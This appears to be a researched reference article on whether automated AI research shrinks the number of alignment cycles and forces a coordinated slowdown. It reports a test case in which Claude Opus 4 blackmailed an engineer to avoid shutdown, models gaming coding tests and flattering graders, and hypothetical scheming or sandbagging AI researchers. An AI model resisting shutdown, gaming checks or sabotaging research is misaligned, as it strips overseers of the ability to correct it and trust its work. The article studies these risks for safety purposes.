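# Whether iterative alignment needs a coordinated slowdown when AI automates AI research

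## Iterative alignment and what faster research does to it

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. The large AI companies work on it mostly by iteration. They train a system, test it for failures, fix what they find and apply the lessons to the next system. Iterative alignment needs time between systems. Nobody knows how much time there will be, because AI now does a growing share of the work of building AI systems.

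Companies and research groups have responded with plans to slow or pause development as that share grows. Some plans are for a single company, while others would have every leading developer, or the governments of the United States and China, accept the same limits. If research speeds up a lot, people who trust iteration and hope that one careful company is enough may be relying, without saying so, on rivals to make binding agreements or merge their projects.

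### One cycle, from failure to fix

An alignment cycle is one round of finding a failure, fixing it and checking the fix on a new model. In a well-documented example from 2025, Anthropic researchers put the company's model Claude Opus 4 into invented scenarios where it worked as an agent, using software tools on its own, and faced an ethical dilemma. In the best-known scenario, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

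The failure was harder to explain than to find. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer technical account of the same work, considers several possible causes. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or training on other tasks might have had bad side effects. Safety training might also have left a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, which includes plenty of fiction about rogue machines. The evidence pointed to the gap. Nearly all the safety training consisted of chat, while the scenarios gave the model tools. In a related test, the model also behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

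The team tried the obvious fix, training a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining temptations very similar to those in the tests, but this only reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three such tests from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. A third set of examples used scenarios unlike the tests, in which a user describes their own dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on this set produced the same improvement with 1/28 of the data.

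The researchers then tested the retrained models on assessments that the repair did not target, and confirmed that the gains lasted through further training. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test.

Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, gives release dates that roughly show how long the fixes took. Opus 4 came out on 22 May 2025, Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September and Opus 4.5 on 24 November. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but Anthropic had trained it on imitations of the blackmail test, and Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did. So a fix for the symptom took a little over four months and a fix that generalised took about six, though release dates are a crude measure because companies do not time releases by their alignment work alone. Training on the test can leave a developer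 worse informed than before, because the test stops detecting a problem that is still there.

### Whether the lessons carry over

Iteration makes sense only if what researchers learn from one model applies to the next. On the continuity view, it does, because each generation resembles the last closely enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan for artificial general intelligence, explicitly assumes this continuity, with general capabilities rising fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase. If so, developers can test their methods as they go and prepare for the next few steps up in scale, without having to defend against arbitrarily powerful systems today.

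Shah and colleagues base their case for the assumption partly on how heavily funded research works. Thousands of people divide a large problem into many small ones, and a breakthrough on one seldom does much to solve the whole problem, because the unsolved parts become the bottleneck. Surprises do happen on narrow tasks, but performance almost never goes from chance level to above 90% in one step of scaling. They can accept an occasional surprise as long as it is modest and confined to a narrow skill.

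The continuity assumption is that capability grows smoothly relative to its inputs, one of which is research effort. It does not limit how fast capability grows in calendar time. If automated researchers put ten years of effort into a single year, ten years' worth of progress may arrive in that year, and the assumption still holds. Each advance would remain small, but people would have less time to respond before the next one. Someone can therefore fully accept the continuity view and still have no assurance that there will be time to act on it.

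The case for iterative alignment has a second weakness, because capability could pass the point where people can check a model's work even without a sudden jump. Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, expects the path to an automated alignment researcher to look "pretty continuous", so that safeguards can develop alongside the models. But Leike also describes present work as alignment "on easy mode", since people can still read and judge what the models produce. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains that developers have a reliable answer to iterate against when a person can check a transcript, but lose it when the system is smarter than its overseers.

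The opposite view is that the first really dangerous failure may allow no second try. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, makes this argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI), using examples from engineering and war. NASA built its Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio from Earth. In 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another. France built the Maginot Line on the lessons of the First World War and was defeated in the Second when Germany invaded through the Ardennes. The invasion was a continuous process, with one battalion following another, but France still could not learn from it fast enough.

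Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, ties the "critical" try to the first point at which AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried, and notes that developers still learn from failures before then. Carlsmith also notes that people have sometimes succeeded on the first try at very hard things, such as the moon landing, by practising in settings that were similar enough and less dangerous. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay thought the disagreement was about whether developers can learn enough from the safe tries.

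That seems right, and the historical cases cannot settle it. They show that a gradual process can move faster than people can learn from it, but not how quickly lessons about today's models lose their value for tomorrow's. The Viking case is the most worrying because the error destroyed the means of correcting errors, and an AI system able to resist retraining would do the same. Still, both sides have a reason to care how many cycles come before the critical try. If lessons carry over, each extra cycle makes that try safer. If Yudkowsky is right, even the full number may be too few, and losing most of them would probably make matters worse.

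### When AI does the research

Automated AI research means AI systems doing most or all of the work of developing better AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company's staff moved partway toward this. They first copied code snippets from chatbots, then let agents edit whole files, and then let agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, while people still chose most of the problems.

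Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI models improve the next models, which then improve their own successors. Writers disagree about whether it has begun, partly because they use the term differently. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and builds its successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June that this had not happened. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), uses it more loosely in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to mean AI's growing part in building the next generation. He wrote in September that this was starting to happen across the industry.

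Shah and colleagues use a simple growth equation to examine whether such a loop would keep accelerating. If AI does all the research with a fixed stock of computing power, the efficiency of AI software, *A*, grows at a rate proportional to *A* raised to the power λ − β + 1. Here λ measures how much extra progress extra research effort yields, and β measures how fast new ideas become harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if λ is larger than β, and more time if λ is smaller.

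The ratio λ/β is therefore the key quantity, but there is little evidence about it. Shah and colleagues cite estimates from Erdil and colleagues that put it at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. For several other kinds of software, the median estimate is above 1, though not by a statistically significant margin. The equation also ignores the computing power that experiments use, which makes it overestimate growth, and holds the stock of chips fixed, which makes it underestimate growth. Given these figures, the loop could either run away or fizzle out.

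If the loop does keep accelerating, AI could go from roughly human-level to far superhuman in months instead of many years, in a compressed takeoff. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses an example in which AI goes from fully automating coding to beating top human experts at virtually every cognitive task in a year and a half.

Alignment work would speed up too, but perhaps not by as much. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how fast the whole can go. When Claude began producing far more code, human review became the bottleneck. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) considers the scariest scenarios to be those where capability research takes off while safety work is still limited by slow, scarce human labor. In the blackmail case, AI could draft training examples and rewrite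 answers, but it was up to researchers to work out why the model misbehaved and whether a score of 3% meant anything outside the test.

### Counting the cycles

Some arithmetic makes the problem easier to see. It is this reference's own illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that AI would reach some dangerous level of capability in *T* months at today's pace, and that an alignment cycle takes *c* months. Developers then have *T/c* cycles before the dangerous level. Now let research speed up *s* times, and let a share *a* of each cycle speed up with it, while the rest takes as long as before. The number of cycles becomes:

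cycles available = (T/s) ÷ (c × ((1 − a) + a/s))

The top of the fraction is the shortened time to the dangerous level. The bottom is the new length of a cycle, part of which has shrunk. To get back the original *T/c* cycles, someone has to add a delay. Multiply the original number of cycles by the new cycle length, subtract the *T/s* months already available, and the result simplifies to:

delay needed = T × (1 − a) × (1 − 1/s)

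Take *T* = 24 months, *c* = 3 months and a tenfold speed-up. At today's pace there would be eight cycles.

| Share of each cycle that speeds up (*a*) | Length of a cycle, months | Cycles available | Delay needed, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | about 1.5 | 10.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | about 4.2 | about 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 8 | 0 |

Even with half of alignment work automated, fewer than two of the eight cycles remain. Each would cover more than sixteen months of progress at today's pace, compared with three months now. So even on the continuity view, the gap between one tested model and the next gets much wider.

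The share *a* also matters more than the size of the speed-up, so people who argue over whether AI will accelerate research five times or fifty times are focusing on the less important number. With *a* at 0.5, even a doubling of research speed requires a delay of six months. A tenfold speed-up requires 10.8 months, and an infinite one requires twelve months.

The arithmetic treats *s* and *a* as constants, though both would change during a takeoff. It uses eight cycles as the standard because today's pace would give that many, but nobody has shown that eight is enough or that four would be too few. It assumes that failures are visible and survivable, which Yudkowsky doubts. It also counts every cycle equally, though the round that cut misbehaviour from 22% to 15% was worth less than the one that cut it to 3%, and a round that only teaches a model to pass the test may do more harm than good.

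The value of a month of delay also depends on when it comes. Amodei compares alignment work on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and thinks researchers can learn far more from current models. The AI Futures Project likewise prefers to delay late in a takeoff, when haste is riskier and the available AI systems can help more. If months differ this much, they are a poor unit for delay, but they are hard to do without because rivals measure their leads over each other in months.

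### Pausing and pacing

A developer can obtain the delay by pausing or by pacing. A pause temporarily stops a stated activity, such as training or deployment. Pacing deliberately limits the rate of progress without stopping it. Amodei stresses this distinction, saying that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Given the numbers above, pacing could be mild. With *a* at 0.5, it would add 10.8 months to a full-speed takeoff of 2.4 months, for a total of 13.2, and capabilities would still advance about 1.8 times as fast as they do today. A pause of the same length that banned all training would interrupt the iteration it was meant to allow time for, because every cycle includes training a corrected model and checking it. A pause helps iteration only if it lets developers retrain models without making them more capable.

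Proposals for pacing rely on a few tools. An AI research compute cap limits the computing power a company may use to develop more capable AI. A waiting period bars a company from using a new model to improve future ones for a fixed time after training. Other proposals would make progress conditional on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Several plans would check compliance through embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside each developer with nearly the same access as an employee.

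### Who has to slow down

A developer's lead is the calendar time a rival would need to reach its present level. If the delay needed is shorter than the lead, the developer can slow down alone and still reach the dangerous level first. If the delay is longer, the rival must slow down too, or it will reach the dangerous level first without having done the extra cycles.

Suppose the lead is six months, the midpoint of the AI Futures Project's four-to-eight-month estimate of America's lead over China. In the example, the leader could then manage alone only if AI sped up more than about 72% of each alignment cycle. The delay would be 2.2 months if AI sped up 90% of each cycle, but far longer than the lead if it sped up only 50%. A single company's lead may be much shorter than six months, because its nearest competitor may be in the same country.

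Worse, a lead shrinks in calendar time when rivals automate their research as well. A rival that needed six months to catch up at the old pace needs two at triple speed, which is less than even the 2.2-month delay, and about eighteen days at ten times the old pace. A rival with fewer chips would presumably speed up less. A slower leader also gives followers less to copy, and the AI Futures Project expects that effect to lengthen the American lead considerably if American companies stopped. But a leader that plans to use its lead late in a takeoff, when the time is most useful, should expect a shorter lead than it has now.

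When the lead is too short, the alternatives are coordination and consolidation. In coordination, the projects stay separate but observe shared limits. It is voluntary if participants can leave without penalty, and binding if law, a treaty or penalties enforce the limits. A rule can bind some rivals and not others. For example, an American statute constrains American developers but not Chinese ones. Consolidation puts separate projects, or their computing power, under common control. The merged projects no longer race each other, but projects outside the merger can still race them.

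In June Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It argued that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who the front-runner is. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that a joint slowdown needs rival companies and several governments to accept the same limits at the same time, and that no treaty obliges them to. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, put the chance of a slowdown at zero. That is too confident, but a plan that depends on everyone's agreement for its safety should at least include what to do without that agreement.

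Every plan raises three questions. The first is how much time it adds, in calendar months, compared with the delay that alignment work needs. The second is what rivals must do to make that time available: nothing, keep a promise, obey a law or give up control of their own projects. The third is what happens if a rival refuses, especially whether the developers who slowed down can speed up again before that rival overtakes them.

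## Plans that rely on AI to speed up alignment work, with no slowdown

If AI speeds up the whole of each alignment cycle as much as it speeds up capability research, the share *a* equals 1 and a developer can keep every cycle without any delay. The plan requires nothing of the developer's rivals, so none of them can spoil it by refusing to cooperate.

### From Superalignment to the automated researcher

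OpenAI committed to this approach in July 2023 with *Introducing Superalignment*, written by Leike, who then worked there, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. They proposed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI promised the new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and the team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. Ten months later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

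That last complaint matters for the whole plan, which depends on rivals slightly more than it seems to. AI labour helps alignment only if the developer uses it for alignment, and a rival that uses all of its AI labour for capabilities will gain ground on that developer.

OpenAI still has a version of this plan. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how its researchers use agents, OpenAI says it has already reached its goal of an automated "research intern". This is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that this system could also work on safety and alignment. But it adds that it should not necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement. Anthropic is even less certain. It thinks that models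 might become aligned and capable enough to find solutions people have missed, but also that today's rare failures might compound as models build their successors.

Neither company promises that automation will make a slowdown unnecessary. Relying only on AI to speed up alignment work is mostly what happens by default if AI research accelerates and nobody slows down.

### Why alignment research might keep pace

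Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* is the fullest analysis of whether people can hand this work to AI. Its central idea is the "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term that goes back to Leike. This is an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. People would only have to align a system good enough to help with the rest, which ought to be easier than working out how to align a superintelligence themselves.

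Alignment research is suited to automation in several ways. Researchers can run a model as often as they like, change its training and look at its internals, which is far more access than a neuroscientist has to a brain. The experiments run at computer speed. They often need much less computing power than capability experiments, so alignment research may gain more than capability research from an abundance of AI researchers.

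Carlsmith also points out that capability research has evaluation problems too. Models already cheat on the kinds of coding task capability research depends on, for example by passing the tests without solving the problem, and they flatter the people who judge their plans. Where such faults hold back alignment research, they will often hold back capability research as well, and developers have strong commercial reasons to fix them. In the opening model, whatever keeps *a* low may also keep the speed-up *s* low.

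This is a good argument, though it covers only the faults that the two kinds of research share.

### How fast research is moving

The best-known measure of AI's research ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives models a large set of mostly software tasks that people have also attempted, and rates each task by how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

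Outside reanalyses support the trend more strongly than the exact figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

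AI agents perform less impressively inside the companies. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They monitor training runs well, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. These figures come from the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares company data of this kind with horizons extrapolated from METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

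A model can have a short horizon on messy work and still save its users a lot of time, so neither kind of horizon shows how much faster a company is progressing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and employee interviews, and concludes that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range around that figure as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR guessed AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Because of METR's assessment, they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately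 slows down.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR on much of the reasoning, including the part about bottlenecks, which matters most for what happens next.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from below 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, but such a steep rise in six months is hard to explain by lenient grading alone. However, work that an AI leads does not necessarily go faster.

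Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one new model's unusually strong score to extra computing power and organisational investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains in an interview published on 29 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

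Something may have changed in six weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely. An interview remark without a number should not outweigh the October data. One leading company seems to have roughly doubled its pace, and another may only be starting to speed up.

### What a doubling means for the number of cycles

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a twofold speed-up in capabilities progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square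 root of experiment compute. To make discovery two to three times as fast by adding labour alone, a company would then need four to nine times as much labour (the square of the speed-up).

Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve. Such self-reports tend to be too high, but the rough agreement between the two figures is encouraging.

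Cotra's model supports the no-slowdown plan better than its defenders' usual arguments do. If alignment research depends less on experiment compute than capabilities research does, the same increase in labour speeds it up more. With compute fixed, ten times the labour makes research about 3.2 times as fast if labour and compute have equal weight, and about 6.3 times as fast if labour has a weight of 0.8 and compute 0.2. These weights are only illustrative, but they show how alignment research could progress faster than capabilities research with the same AI helpers.

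The opening model did not allow for this, because it sped up part of the alignment cycle by the same factor *s* as capability research. Let AI speed up that part by a different factor, *r*. Developers keep all their cycles if the new cycle, as a fraction of the old one, is no longer than 1/*s*:

(1 − a) + a/r ≤ 1/s

If capabilities advance twice as fast and AI makes its part of the alignment work six times as fast, alignment keeps pace as long as AI's share of each cycle, *a*, is at least 0.6. On these assumptions, people could do the other 40% without AI's help, and nobody would need to slow down today.

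The margin disappears as capability research accelerates. At *s* = 5, with *r* still at six, *a* must reach 0.96. Even if AI did its part instantly, the remaining work would have to fit into 1/*s* of the old cycle. For a three-month cycle, that is about six weeks at double speed and nine days at ten times the speed, so the plan would fail at the higher speed if the remaining work could not be shortened to nine days. The plan may therefore work early in a takeoff and fail in the most dangerous part, and early success would be poor evidence that it will keep working.

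### Judging the results

Carlsmith thinks the main obstacle is evaluating the AI's work. Developers can train an AI to do almost anything they can reliably score, and they can trust its work much more easily when they can check it. Some research can be judged by whether a number goes up, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. In ordinary science, researchers also have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but further experiments can settle many disagreements. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, people can judge the work only by thinking and arguing about it. This includes philosophy and parts of alignment, such as deciding which dangers to prepare for and whether a safety case holds up.

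Capability research benefits from many quantitative measures of progress. Alignment research has some too, as an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows. Agents running on Claude studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and they designed every experiment themselves. The goal was to close as much as possible of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, without using those answers. Anthropic reports that two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing, or $22.50 an hour.

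However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents greatly sped up the middle of a cycle, but people still decided what to measure, and somebody had to check whether the result held in those models. The blackmail fix had the same difficulty.

METR's recent tasks come closer to that kind of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing evaluations is everyday alignment work, and scoring philosophical arguments is about as close as a test can get to conceptual research. However, newer models such as Opus 5.5 are what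 METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year ago were clearly below it.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran a broader test on tasks drawn from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it graded six recent models by hand against the standard it expects of employees. None met that standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. The faults Epoch describes would be serious in alignment research. Models recycled existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a particular problem for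 any scheme in which AI checks AI.

Anthropic also tested models' research judgment directly, using 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Models proposed a next step at each moment, and a separate model, given the session's outcome, compared the proposals with what the researcher did. It rated Claude Mythos Preview's proposal better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at another 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' proposals better only about 20% of the time. On this evidence, AI is already useful for catching a researcher's mistakes but not yet good enough to replace a researcher who is on the right track.

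*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) argues that automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no AI sabotaged anything, because some of the work involves "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. The plan it criticises starts by having agents write code, run experiments and design evaluations, once developers have confirmed that the agents are not scheming. The paper defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, so an agent that occasionally games its score could still pass this check. A developer could do everything the plan requires and still deploy a misaligned model by mistake.

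Carlsmith's partial answer is to automate the testable work first and use it to improve how people judge the rest. For instance, researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people catch them. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach those results. This approach seems the most promising route to a higher *a*, but each experiment also takes time, and success on planted errors may not carry over to errors that occur naturally.

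### Trusting the researcher

If some of the AI researchers were scheming rather than merely fallible, they could sabotage the work or hold back good ideas (sandbagging). Carlsmith compares checking their work to reviewing an employee's code. A review that catches honest mistakes may miss bugs the employee has deliberately hidden, so the reviewer also needs to know whether the employee can be trusted.

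Carlsmith thinks that early automated researchers may well not scheme, especially if they arrive soon and resemble current models. If they do scheme, developers might detect it and train it away. If that fails, developers might still get useful work out of untrustworthy systems by checking every result very strictly, but Carlsmith finds this frightening and would first look for another plan, such as restraining capabilities.

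Mistakes can also be harder to recover from in alignment research. A company can repeat a failed capability run, but it may not get a second chance if the safety case for a dangerous system is flawed. A sensible developer would therefore keep human checks in alignment research longer than in capability research, which lowers *a* for reasons unrelated to the AI's ability.

Carlsmith suggests letting automated research run ahead while people evaluate it and step in only when they find a problem. Research would then not have to wait for human review, but later experiments could build on work nobody had checked yet. The time saved therefore depends on how often reviewers find serious problems.

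### Waiting for training runs and for results

Every cycle includes training a corrected model, and extra researchers do not make a training run finish sooner. This has mattered little so far, because many repairs, including the one for blackmail, need only a short round of additional training. Carlsmith warns that this would change if scheming came from pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Researchers would then have to experiment with different forms of pretraining, which would quickly become expensive.

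AI may shorten training runs. At each release, Anthropic asks its new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that these figures do not translate into faster training of real models, and a developer could use any savings to train a larger model rather than shorten the run.

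Some alignment research takes far longer than one repair. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to explain fully how neural networks work inside, which has proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced a shift towards safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months. Turning a model's internal activity into readable text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on its deployed models. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

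The team works at a company whose researchers have some of the most capable AI help in the world, and it still plans up to 18 months ahead. If capabilities advanced at twice the old pace, 18 months would bring three years' worth of progress, and at ten times the pace they would bring fifteen. Some projects will pay off sooner, but the team gave up a more ambitious goal to stay within the 18-month limit. This suggests that AI assistance has not yet sped up this kind of research enough to make the old goal practical.

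Carlsmith sees promise in automating alignment research but does not conclude that developers can do without restraint. In his view, successful automation would reduce how much delay is needed, but doing a great deal of alignment research frantically in the middle of a takeoff would still be extremely dangerous, and extra time would still be valuable.

### Whether extra time would help

Some people who trust iteration oppose a slowdown for a different reason. They argue that alignment researchers need feedback from new models, so holding models back also holds back alignment. Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the open research group EleutherAI, made this case in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). Belrose argued that alignment researchers had effectively been through a pause before large language models existed, and had produced theories of little practical use because they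 had no strong models to test. Belrose also feared that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so the next model could be a sudden large step, and developers would lose the gradual progress that makes iteration safe.

Amodei agrees that slowing down in 2023 made "little sense", because nobody could say what they would do with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so researchers could not use them to learn how such failures arise. They can learn this from current models, which Amodei calls an almost endless gold mine of insight. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time for alignment.

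Belrose and Amodei disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both think the value of extra time depends on how much researchers can learn from the available models, and the models have changed since 2023. Amodei runs a company that would benefit if its competitors slowed down too, but there is evidence, independent of his word, that researchers could use more time with current models. The blackmail failure appeared only once models could act as agents, and finding a general fix took about six months. Lindsey's team cannot yet fully explain existing models. Anthropic also says its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue, and researchers could work through that backlog without a more capable model.

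Belrose's argument is still a reason to avoid a long halt. The agents' result on weak supervision did not carry over cleanly to larger models, and researchers could learn this only by testing it on them. If capability stayed fixed, researchers would eventually run short of new things to learn, though nobody knows whether that would take three months or three years. Her worry about a jump in capability after the halt is also reasonable. Both points favour developing new models in small steps, with more work done on each, over stopping entirely.

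Automation also makes each month of delay more useful. With *a* at 0.6 and AI doing its part six times as fast, a three-month cycle takes a month and a half, so a six-month delay has room for four cycles instead of two. If these numbers are anywhere near right, automated alignment is a reason to want a slowdown, though people often present it as the alternative to one.

### Findings that would raise or lower *a*

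No measurement so far gives *a* directly, and the most striking ones are weak evidence about it. Longer time horizons and a larger share of AI-written code speed up alignment work, but they also speed up capability research, so they could raise *s* and leave developers with fewer cycles than before.

A more relevant result would be a repeat of the weak-supervision experiment in which the agents' method worked on production-scale models without people reworking it. If METR's staff began to find most AI-designed evaluations useful, AI could take over another stage that people now handle. Opus 5.5's borderline results make this plausible within a model generation or two. Carlsmith's planted-error experiments could show whether reviewers can work faster without missing more errors. Interpretability tools that reliably revealed an AI researcher's intentions would help most, because people could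 then check less of the AI's work.

Other evidence would strengthen the case for a slowdown. A single confirmed case of an AI sabotaging alignment research, or a persuasive AI-written safety assessment that later proved wrong, would force developers to check everything more slowly. If evidence showed that scheming arises in pretraining, each fix would require a long and expensive pretraining run.

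Developers could also measure the share more directly by recording how many days of each alignment cycle go to experiments, retraining, human review and waiting, and how those numbers change with each new model. OpenAI already studies where its researchers spend their time. The same figures for its alignment teams alone would be better evidence of whether the no-slowdown plan can work than another doubling of the time horizon.

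## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its revision in 2026

If AI cannot speed up alignment work enough, a company can pause to let its safety work catch up. Anthropic promised to do that in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The promise applied almost regardless of what other developers did, but in February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with commitments that depend heavily on other developers' actions.

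### How the original pledge worked

Anthropic built the policy from if-then commitments. It named capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people create biological weapons, and set out the safeguards a model would need beyond each one. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would hold it back. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company's safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

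The safeguards came in numbered sets called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic specified the lower levels in detail and activated the third, ASL-3, for some models in May 2025. It left the fourth and higher levels mostly undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards models several generations away would need.

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy added a threshold for AI research ability. Anthropic feared that models able to speed up AI development could bring advances faster than it could evaluate them. The company split this threshold in two in March 2025, according to a log of the policy's revisions by Anthropic (2026). A model would cross the lower threshold if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from a misaligned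 model and explain how it had dealt with them.

This design suits iterative alignment well. Development pauses only when the evidence points to a specific unsolved problem and resumes once researchers have solved it, so nobody has to decide in advance how long the pause should last. The pause also comes late, when the models worth studying already exist.

Such a pledge does require tests that give enough warning. The first version called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning well before further scaling carried a model over a threshold. A year later Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict that far ahead with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, so the pledge relied on the continuity view too. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because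 the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. That was reasonable in 2024, but if progress doubles in speed, six months will bring as much change as a year did then.

### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

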